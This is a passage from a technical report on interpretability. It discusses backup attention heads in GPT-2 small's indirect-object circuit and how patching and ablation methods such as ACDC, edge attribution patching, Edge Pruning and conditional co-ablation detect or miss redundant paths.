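Every class contained several heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected there were more copies. To check, they ablated all three name movers in the full model. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative heads subtracted less from it, and one of them, head 10.7, now contributed to it. The drop was only 5% because some heads contributed more and others subtracted less. If the negative heads respond to a prediction that the model has already begun to make, they would have less to suppress without the name movers.

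The original search had missed the new contributors because it measured direct effects in a normal run, where theirs were small. Wang and colleagues picked eight of them as backup name movers, requiring that each head belong to no other class and have a direct effect of more than 2% after the ablation. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

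The eight backup name mover heads behave differently from one another. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already resembled name movers before the ablation, in what they attended to and what they wrote. Two more, 10.2 and 11.9, attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 favored the first "John", the wrong answer, and 9.7 attended to the second "John". The term "backup" describes the effect of these heads in one experiment, and leaves open whether each head changes its behavior or was already doing the job on a smaller scale.

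Later researchers have nevertheless treated the list as settled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the eight heads as ground truth for evaluating methods that search for backups, so a method can score lower for classifying heads differently from the 2% threshold. The backup behavior is better established than the exact membership of the list. *ObserverBench* (2026) and Erramilli's *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) both reproduced it by ablating whole groups of these heads.

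Wang and colleagues suggested that the model developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Some informal evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. Commenters on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* discuss a remark by one of the paper's authors that GPT-Neo also seems to have some backup heads, and they describe GPT-Neo as trained without dropout.

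### How much the 26 heads can do alone

With all attention heads outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is a good result for a circuit that contains 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and token positions, but the ablation left all the MLP layers intact.

Ablating any single MLP layer other than the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later layers may be redundant, like the voters in Model 1, or each may make a small contribution that adds to the others. Wang and colleagues did not investigate which. The faithfulness score therefore shows only that the 26 heads suffice when every MLP layer is intact, not that they suffice by themselves.

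*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the 2022 test ablated whole heads, not the connections between them. This also made the test lenient, because heads inside the circuit could still influence each other through connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for this circuit and others are very sensitive to choices such as what to ablate.

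Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later ran a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations on every path the hypothesis does not name with activations from a different prompt. The circuit kept about 50% of the logit difference when its paths could pass through any MLP layer, and 22% when Variengien excluded most of the circuit's paths through MLP layers. Variengien attributes the drop from the paper's 87% partly to resampling, which is more destructive here than mean ablation, and partly to testing paths instead of heads. The standard deviation across prompts was larger than the mean, so both averages are better treated as rough estimates.

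An ablation that preserves information the task needs can also make useful components look redundant. In early drafts, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary task prompts. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, their companion post, reports that ablating the duplicate token and induction heads then seemed to have little effect, because the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated. Someone who saw only the small effect might have concluded that the model had backups for those heads.

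### Looking for a subset that exposes an omission

In the completeness test, Wang and colleagues describe the incompleteness scores for the ten random subsets and the whole classes of heads as small. If they had tested only these sets, they would have concluded that the circuit was complete.

The greedy search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. A score that high would arise, for example, if the full model kept most of its ability and the circuit lost all of its own. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times, sampling ten heads at each step. They also scored the intermediate subsets, so a gap that opened early and closed later would still count.

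They list four of the resulting subsets:

- 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2
- 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 8.6, 5.8 and 4.11
- 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11
- 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8 and 2.2

Wang and colleagues could not interpret these subsets, each of which mixes heads from several classes. Every subset includes at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, both of which help to detect the repeated name. Only the last includes a backup name mover. One possible explanation is that the full model has other ways to detect repetition that the circuit omits. The evidence for this is weak, since there are four subsets and the search chose heads only for their effect on the circuit.

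In Wang and colleagues' table of minimality results, the circuit scores 2.62 with all its heads and 2.11 without the name movers, a loss of 19%. The same ablation lowered the full model's score by only 5%. The backups in the circuit therefore compensate less well than the full model does, which suggests that some of the full model's compensation comes from heads outside the circuit.

In absolute terms, the full model scores about 3.4 without its name movers and the circuit scores 2.1, so the incompleteness score would be about 1.3, which is hard to reconcile with the description "small". The table gives 2.62 for the whole circuit, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10, so the numbers may come from different runs. Adding the missing 0.48 to the circuit's score still leaves a gap of about 0.8.

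### A smaller circuit with a better faithfulness score

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naive circuit" of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It excludes the backup and negative name movers. This is roughly the circuit a researcher would have proposed without ablating the name movers.

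The naive circuit's score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the full circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller naive circuit would be the better explanation.

The minimality table suggests why. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score from 2.62 to 4.07. The naive circuit omits these heads, but it also omits backups and fuzzy heads that mostly support the right answer. The effects of these omissions largely cancel, like those of the omitted voters worth +0.2 and −0.2 in the additive version of Model 1. Unlike in that model, the completeness test could detect the problem here, because each head's effect depends on which other heads are active.

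Ablating whole classes of heads easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, and so did ablating random subsets. In both tests, the full model scored much higher than the circuit. When the name movers are ablated, the circuit has no heads left that copy the answer, while the full model still has its backups. The trio in Model 1 was also easy to identify as incomplete because it had no backups.

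Under greedy search, however, the two circuits did about equally badly. Doubling the number of heads fixed the failures that the easier tests found but did not reduce the largest gap that greedy search found. This does not show that the circuits are equally incomplete, because the gap can hardly exceed the full model's score of 3.56 unless a circuit starts to prefer the wrong name. A gap of 3.09 is already near that limit, and two circuits can both reach it even if one omits much more than the other. The number of subsets that produce a large gap, or the number of heads a researcher must ablate before one appears, would be more informative.

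| Test | Full circuit (26 heads) | Naive circuit (13 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the faithfulness test | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random subsets | small gaps | large gaps |
| Whole classes | small gaps, according to the paper | large gaps |
| Greedy search | gaps up to 3.09 | similarly large gaps |

### Choosing K for each head

For most heads in the minimality test, Wang and colleagues chose the rest of the head's class as K. This is a natural choice if heads in the same class can replace each other. Some heads needed a different K, as the table shows. The effects are percentages of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

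| Class | Heads ablated first (K) | Effect of then ablating the head |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | those name movers already tested, starting with none | 6–10% |
| Negative name movers | the other negative head | 22–26% |
| S-inhibition | the other three in the class | 5–22% |
| Induction: 5.5 and 6.9 | the other three in the class | 14–32% |
| Induction: 5.8 and 5.9 | both negative heads | 7–21% |
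| Duplicate token | the other two in the class | 13–37% |
| Previous token | the other one in the class | 12–27% |
| Six of the backups | the name movers and the backups already tested | 3–12% |
| Backups 9.0 and 11.9 | all name movers and negative heads, apparently including the other backups | 1% |

Ablating the backups in sequence shows how redundancy hides the importance of individual heads. With the three name movers removed, the circuit scored 2.11. Ablating six backups one after another lowered the score to 0.81, although no single ablation lowered it by more than 0.42. The size of each drop also depends on the order of ablation, so the percentages don't measure the backups' relative importance.

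The other classes are less replaceable within the circuit. Its score fell to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads and to 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, but only to 2.11 without the name movers. Removing the heads that write the answer therefore lowers the score less than removing the heads that determine which name to write.

Wang and colleagues count all 26 heads as passing, since each had an effect of at least 1%. This is generous for heads 9.0 and 11.9, which changed the score by only 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41, after nearly every other head that writes to the output had been ablated. The two published values for the intact circuit differ by 0.48, twelve times as much. Differences within a single run are probably more precise than that, but the paper gives no error estimate for them. Noise also makes a head more likely to pass, because researchers can try several subsets and the head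 needs only one that works.

This test also uses only the absolute size of a change. Name mover 9.6 therefore passes, even though ablating it after the other two raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, presumably because the remaining heads more than made up for its loss. The result shows that 9.6 interacts with the rest of the circuit, but not that the circuit needs it to choose the right name.

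### What the circuit leaves out

The greedy subsets show that the circuit is incomplete, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails the most challenging tests. It is harder to identify what is missing. Adding the eight backup heads only partly fixed the problem. Other heads may have fallen just below the 2% threshold, and heads that stand in for the duplicate detectors would not have appeared, because the researchers looked for new contributors only after ablating the name movers and not after ablating the other classes.

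The circuit may also differ from one sentence to another. All the scores are averages over 15 templates and many names, but the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean. In *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, the researchers say they have no good explanation for this variation and suspect that each template uses a slightly different circuit. When a reader asked whether this meant the circuit was incomplete, they agreed that it was, in the sense that it could not account for the full range of the model's outputs. They expected the missing circuits to be variations on the one they had described.

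Variengien came to a similar view after the causal scrubbing experiments. Variengien's best guess was that the published circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the high logit difference, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description.

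## Finding alternative paths with two kinds of patching

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating all three name movers together. They could choose that group because they already knew what its members did. At NeurIPS 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a search for alternative paths that doesn't require this knowledge. It patches every connection twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compares the results.

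The method works on edges, each of which runs from a sender to a receiver. A receiver usually has several senders, and Chen and colleagues describe three ways it can combine their outputs. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver adds up the senders' separate contributions.

They built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads that feed an MLP layer. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER version, where one head outputs 1.5. The table shows what the MLP layer computes from x, the sum of the two outputs. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

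| Gate | MLP output | Both heads active | One active | None active | Effect of noising one head | Effect of denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising starts with both heads active and corrupts one. In the OR gate, the other head keeps the output at 1, so neither head seems to matter. Denoising starts with both heads corrupted and restores one. Restoring either head raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both.

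The AND gate behaves the opposite way. Corrupting either head breaks the gate, so noising finds both. Restoring one head has no effect while the other is still corrupted, so denoising one head at a time finds neither. Noising and denoising both find the members of an ADDER gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) had already made this argument for AND and OR gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a neuron that fires only when both words are present. Corrupting either word's signal stops the neuron from firing, while restoring only one signal in a corrupted run has no effect. They compare backup heads to OR gates, but note that real backups compensate only in part. In the study they cite, backups replaced about 70% of a lost effect, which leaves about 30% for noising to detect.

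The IOI circuit shows both patterns. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Name mover 9.9 had the largest effect of any head under denoising (2.58) but ranked only twelfth under noising (0.29). The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked 4–12 under denoising but 15–128 under noising. The nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads behaved more like members of AND gates. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising.

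These patterns depend on the corrupted prompt. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.92 when it only swapped the two names. A head can therefore look like part of an AND or OR gate with one set of prompts and like part of an ADDER gate with another.

### How three search methods treat an OR gate

Most automated searches for circuits use noising, but they don't all handle an OR gate in the same way.

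*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search that starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output. At each receiver, ACDC corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures how much each corruption increases the KL divergence between the output and the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

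Suppose that two edges form an OR gate. Corrupting the edge that ACDC tests first has no effect, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting the remaining edge then has a large effect, so ACDC keeps it. The user chooses the testing order, and reversing it would reverse which edge ACDC keeps. Conmy and colleagues confirmed on a toy OR gate that ACDC keeps one input and drops the other. In one of their experiments, on a small model that continues repeated sequences, changing the order produced noticeably better circuits, though they did not trace the difference to OR gates.

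Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each edge from a gradient, the slope of the score as the sender's output changes. It multiplies this slope by the difference between the sender's normal and corrupted outputs. EAP is fast because it needs only a few passes through the model to estimate the effects of all edges. But it scores each edge with all the others in place, so it misses that removing one OR edge makes the other essential.

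The toy gates show why this fails. With both heads active, x is 2, where the OR function has a slope of 0, so both scores are 0. With both heads corrupted, x is 0 and the slope is 1, so a denoising version of EAP gives each head a score of 1. For the AND gate, the slope is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. EAP therefore misses every OR edge under noising and every AND edge under denoising.

Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*). It gives each edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of the edge's normal and corrupted signals. Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while reducing the number of edges, and a final step rounds each mask to 0 or 1. One edge of an OR gate is enough to match the output, so training tends to remove the other. The objective is the same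 whichever edge is kept, so the masks' starting values determine which one remains. Bhaskar and colleagues found that different random seeds gave equally faithful circuits that shared only some of their edges, and they suggested redundancy as a reason.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ablated each edge of a circuit, once in the circuit and once in the full model. This is the subset comparison with K limited to a single edge. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some mattered only to the circuit. They suggest that the circuits may lack backups that the model has. However, the extra effects were small. If a circuit had kept only one edge of an important OR gate, ablating that edge should have done serious damage.

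### The smallest sufficient sets of edges

Chen and colleagues use the three gates to derive the smallest set of edges that passes each of two tests. They call the whole-circuit removal test "completeness."

| Test | AND gates | OR gates | ADDER gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | all edges | one edge per gate | all edges |
| Whole-circuit removal | one edge per gate | all edges | all edges |

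An OR gate works at full strength with any one of its edges, so a faithful circuit can leave out the others. Disabling the gate requires removing all of its edges. An AND gate works only if the circuit includes every edge, so removing any one disables it.

Noising with ACDC or Edge Pruning can therefore find a faithful circuit, but that circuit will fail the removal test if the model has OR gates. EAP finds no OR edges, so its circuits should fail both the faithfulness test and the removal test.

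The derivation assumes that each receiver connects directly to the output. Chen and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a larger example, in which an AND gate and an OR gate each have two senders and feed an ADDER gate that produces the output. By their rule, the smallest set that passes whole-circuit removal has five edges, with one into the AND gate, two into the OR gate and two into the ADDER gate. But cutting the two edges into the ADDER gate reduces the output to zero, so those two pass the test alone. A circuit can therefore do well on whole-circuit removal because it includes a bottleneck near the output, even if it omits alternative paths further back.

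### Running both directions together

To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues run each search method in both directions, noising and denoising. In ACDC, they add the two changes in KL divergence and compare the sum to the threshold. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. In Edge Pruning, they train a separate set of masks for each direction and average them, because training on both objectives at once could make the gradients interfere. They then label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both find it.

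The labels are less reliable than the set of edges as a whole. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will include ADDER edges that the smaller circuit leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Mislabeling was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they aimed for equal sizes from then on. But when the two circuits are the same size, each has the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the numbers of AND and OR edges will match regardless of the model. We can therefore learn little about GPT-2 small from the nearly equal numbers that ACDC produced.

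ACDC also mislabels some edges. Its noising run keeps one edge of each OR gate and its denoising run keeps them all, so one edge appears in both circuits and the labeling rule classifies it as an ADDER edge. A two-edge OR gate is therefore labeled as one OR edge and one ADDER edge, and AND gates lose an edge in the same way. EAP avoids this mistake because its noising run finds no OR edges and its denoising run finds no AND edges.

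Even so, the labels roughly match what Wang and colleagues found by hand. In the IOI circuit that ACDC recovered, OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads of different classes. For example, an induction head received edges from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. Heads of the same class are most likely to be interchangeable, so this is good evidence that the method detects some real redundancy.

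### Experiments on three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small on IOI and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the agreement task, it continues "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

They first checked the labels on IOI by removing either one or two edges into the same receiver, with 30 repetitions for each receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if one removal already disables the gate. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. The OR result is nearly guaranteed, because the method applies that label only to edges that noising missed. The AND result is more informative, because the labeling method doesn't require the second removal to add little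 damage.

Next they compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by the combined method, at matched sizes of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits found by the combined method damaged the model more, as measured by both KL divergence and accuracy. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts.

They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of a pair (the Hamming distance). On IOI, the average distance was larger under noising alone than under the combined method, by the amount shown in the table. Results were similar on the other two tasks.

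| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The combined method gave more consistent circuits in every case, and the benefit was greatest for Edge Pruning, whose results depend on random starting values. Chen and colleagues note that the differences grow with the size of the circuit and attribute this to finding more OR gates. But the differences hardly grow as a share of the circuit's edges, staying between 8% and 10% for Edge Pruning and between 2% and 4% for ACDC. The table shows only the improvement, not how much the combined circuits still differ from one another.

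Chen and colleagues treat this consistency as further support for completeness, but a method can consistently miss the same edges. For example, EAP finds no OR edges under noising, even though they report that it gives the least random circuits of the three methods.

At equal sizes, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than circuits found by denoising alone. Combining the two clearly improved faithfulness only for EAP, because its noising circuits had lacked even the one edge per OR gate that faithfulness requires. Chen and colleagues admit that the small gain in faithfulness over noising makes it difficult to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

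That is partly a limit of the faithfulness test, which cannot give a circuit a higher score for including a second edge of an OR gate. The result is also mildly encouraging, because at a fixed size every added OR edge replaces another edge, and the circuits apparently lost nothing important.

Chen and colleagues expected the labels to be more useful for controlling models. If one task needs an edge and another needs it removed, the tasks don't conflict when the edge belongs to an OR gate in the first task, because another path can replace it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. It translated the circuits for two tasks into logical formulas, used a solver to find the parts that could not all hold at once, and counted those parts to track conflicts between tasks during further training. The count's accuracy depends on whether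 AND and OR correctly describe the redundancy in those models.

### A vote that both directions miss

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of their three gates. In the voting model, where a gate has a quota of q among n voters, an OR gate has q = 1 and an AND gate has q = n. Their method appears unable to handle quotas in between. A majority vote is a familiar example. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks compute with overlapping representations, treats AND, OR and majority votes as settings of one threshold gate that differ only in how many inputs must be on.

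The following is this report's own inference from the published search rules. As Model 1 showed, changing a single voter has no effect in either direction for any quota from 2 to n − 1, so patching one voter at a time misses every voter. With five voters and a quota of three, patching pairs would miss them all too.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues offer a more general way to compare the two directions, but it has the same blind spot. They show that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much its effect depends on the rest of the model:

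interaction = Y(all normal) − Y(only v normal) − Y(only v corrupted) + Y(all corrupted),

where Y is the model's score and v is the component. For a member of an OR gate this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for a member of an AND gate it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For a voter with an intermediate quota it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. All three numbers are therefore zero, as they would be for a component with no part in the task. They also define interaction terms for groups, which can detect the vote, but only if the groups are large enough.

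Greedy search does better than single patches because it leaves earlier changes in place. Suppose five voters, with a quota of three, are tested in order from 1 to 5. The noising search works like the deletion search of Hadad and colleagues, so it removes voters 1 and 2 and keeps voters 3, 4 and 5. The denoising search starts with every voter corrupted and restores voters 1 and 2 without any effect. Restoring another voter would meet the quota, so this search also keeps voters 3, 4 and 5. The combined rule removes voters 1 and 2 as well, because patching them has no effect in either direction.

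In general, greedy noising keeps q voters, the fewest that pass the faithfulness test, and greedy denoising keeps n − q + 1, the fewest that pass the whole-circuit removal test. The smallest sets that Chen and colleagues derive for OR and AND gates are the cases q = 1 and q = n. The combined search keeps the larger of the two numbers, so its circuit passes both tests, but it can still leave voters out. With eleven voters and a quota of two, for example, it keeps ten, and only ten of the 1,024 subsets K expose the missing voter.

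Running the two searches in opposite orders would fix this. If the noising search tests the voters from 1 to 5 and the denoising search tests them from 5 to 1, noising keeps voters 3, 4 and 5 and denoising keeps 1, 2 and 3, so together they find all five. This works for any quota, because the sizes of the two sets, q and n − q + 1, add up to n + 1, so the sets cover all n voters and share exactly one. The method would still mislabel the voters, calling 4 and 5 AND edges, 1 and 2 OR edges and 3 an ADDER edge, although all five do the same thing. The fix would be less reliable in a real network, where the voters would differ in strength and other components would come between them in the search.

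The other two methods also have this problem. EAP gives every voter a score of zero in both directions, because the output is flat when all voters are active and when none are. Edge Pruning could keep q voters in one direction and n − q + 1 in the other, but the starting values would determine which ones, so some voters might appear in neither circuit. Real networks seldom respond in such sharp steps, so single voters might have small effects, but a threshold could still exclude them.

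Patching larger groups is a more direct solution. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that the method of Chen and colleagues fixes in advance which interactions to look for. Their method trains a ranking of attention heads by patching sets of heads that start large and gradually shrink. Corrupting n − q + 1 voters together would leave too few to meet the quota, so this search could at least detect a vote. But it could select only that many voters and leave out the rest, since corrupting more would do no further damage.

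In tests on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training on shrinking sets worked better than training on single heads, but only slightly better than ordinary noising of one head at a time. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, the score for damage from removing the top-ranked heads was 0.65 for the new method with default settings and 0.64 for ordinary noising. Either the redundancy in these tasks rarely hides a head completely, or the new method also misses much of it.

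Denoising finds alternative paths that are already active alongside the main path, but patching single components in both directions can also miss a path that is inactive in a normal run, such as the backup B₂ in Model 2. Denoising B₂ has no more effect than noising it, because denoising restores B₂'s output from the normal run, in which B₁ suppressed B₂.

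## Finding backup heads by removing the main ones first

A backup that does nothing in a normal run should start to affect the output once the components it backs up are removed. Gong and colleagues use this idea to search for backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The user names a main set of components, such as the three name movers in the IOI circuit. The method then ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main set already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much larger their effect is the second time.

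### The growth score

Call the main set K, as in the completeness test, and let z(A) be the model's logits after ablating a set A. Ablating head u changes the logits by

d(u) = z(∅) − z({u})

in the intact model and by

d(u | K) = z(K) − z(K∪{u})

when the main set is already missing. The score is

growth(u) = E(d(u | K)) − E(d(u)),

where E is the size of a change. To calculate it, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the change across the whole vocabulary, weight each token by its probability in the intact model, and average over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation never uses the right answer, so the search needs no labels. GPT-2 small has 141 heads outside the main set, and scoring them all takes about 280 runs per prompt.

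### Why the intact model can hide a backup

To prove that ordinary importance scores can miss a backup, Gong and colleagues construct a model whose output is

q + (1 − q)b.

Here q is 1 if the main set is present and 0 if not, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1, but the output doesn't depend on it. In the intact model, the output is 1 for any value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The same is true of n, so no score based only on a component's activation, slope and single-ablation effect can distinguish the backup from n. Without the main set, the output equals b, so ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

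When q and b are 0 or 1, this formula is an OR gate, so denoising would also find the backup. The proof therefore rules out finding the backup with scores taken from the intact model, but not with every method that leaves the main set in place. The advantage of removing the main set first is clearer for a backup like B₂ in Model 2, which denoising would miss.

The growth in a head's effect is a measure of interaction. Suppose that the main set is a single component A and the candidate is B, and write D for the damage from an ablation. The interaction is

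I = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B).

Once A is ablated, ablating B lowers performance by a further D(A, B) − D(A), which equals D(B) + I. Removing A therefore changes B's effect by exactly I. This is the interaction term from the previous section with its sign reversed, so it is positive for substitutes.

| Arrangement | D(A) | D(B) | D(A, B) | I | B's effect before and after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
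| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0, then 1 |
| Contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1, then 0 |
| Two errors cancel | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1, then −1 |

With three name movers in K, the change in a head's effect is the sum of seven interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. The method measures only the total, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. The growth score also compares only the sizes of effects, not their signs. In the last row of the table, B's effect changes sign but stays the same size, so its growth is zero.

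Backups can also hide one another. In Model 1 with five voters and a quota of three, removing two voters first reveals the other three, because the vote then fails if any one of them is removed. Removing only one first leaves a spare, so no single further removal changes the result. If three are removed first, the vote has already failed, and removing another has no effect.

### Recovering the known backups

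Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had listed. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A score of 0.5 is chance.

Ranking heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed scored 0.941. The best of four standard importance measures on the intact model, a gradient-based one, scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal scored 0.758, because that ranking still favors heads that matter with or without the name movers. Applying the same before-and-after subtraction to the gradient-based measure raised its result to 0.938. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing the two states, and the choice of effect measure matters much less.

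Subtracting the two effects gave an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and only six of the eight known backups were in the top twenty. Dividing the effects worked better, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default because the ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero and because the decomposition into interactions applies directly to the difference.

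The comparison with 0.665 understates how well these backups can be found in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by co-activation, meaning how closely the size of a head's output varied with the size of the name movers' outputs across prompts. This ranking scored 0.93 without any ablation. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that consider each head separately.

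The test is somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of them were on the original list. Growth scored 0.983 on this second list, compared to 0.444 for single ablation.

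A further control tested whether any equally severe damage would expose the same heads. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to task performance and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets first gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.

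Ablation can also make a head look more important by changing the scale factors in LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Holding these factors at their normal values raised the AUC to 0.983. The backup heads still kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains little of it.

### Freezing the backups

Ablating a head may have a larger effect once the name movers are gone, but this does not prove that the head's response to their absence keeps the model working. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model. A frozen head still makes its normal contribution but cannot increase it to compensate.

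On their prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads by growth lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with large variation between runs. The selected heads' response therefore supports the behavior.

However, a larger loss does not make a head more likely to be a backup. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by co-activation caused a loss of 1.97, although only three of them were known backups. Freezing the eight ranked highest by the best intact-model score caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them were known backups.

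The known backups appear to do only about half of the compensating, as measured by the heads' direct contributions to the answer. When ablation removed the name movers' contribution of 2.52, the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.16. Those 133 include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already found to subtract less after the ablation.

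### A low incompleteness score with the wrong heads

Gong and colleagues next added the selected heads to a circuit that lacked the backups and measured its incompleteness as

|[F(M) − F(M∖K)] − [F(C) − F(C∖K)]|,

where K is always the set of three name movers. The first bracket is the model's loss when they are removed and the second is the circuit's loss.

This test is much easier to pass than the original completeness criterion, because the circuit has to match the model for only one subset, which the researchers chose in advance. The measure also subtracts each side's starting score, so a circuit isn't penalized for performing badly before the subset is removed. If removing the subset lowers the model's score from 3.0 to 2.7 and the circuit's from 1.0 to 0.7, this measure gives 0, while the original gives 2.0.

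The incomplete circuit scored 0.47. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most after the main heads were removed lowered this to 0.24, which is better than the published circuit with all its known backups. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after removal instead gave an even lower score, although only one of them was a known backup.

Gong and colleagues also ablated each selection together with the name movers. The table's last column gives the average absolute difference between the resulting logit difference and the logit difference after ablating the name movers and known backups.

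| How the eight heads were chosen | Known backups among them | Incompleteness after adding them | Distance from ablating the known backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Growth, by subtraction | 4 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Growth, by ratio | 5.75 on average | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Best intact-model score | 0 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
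| At random | 0.25 on average | 0.50 | 1.24 |

A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads. The score compares two losses, and many different sets of heads can change the circuit's loss by the right amount. Eight heads that included no known backups did about as well as the published eight.

Gong and colleagues use the last column to argue that growth identifies the missing branch better than the other methods. Growth does come closest, but its distance of 0.99 is large given that ablating the name movers and all the known backups lowers the score by only 1.30. Random heads were not much further away, at 1.24. Growth has a clearer advantage over the probabilities of all tokens, where its KL divergence from the known ablation was 0.17, compared to 0.47 for random heads.

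### Other behaviors and models

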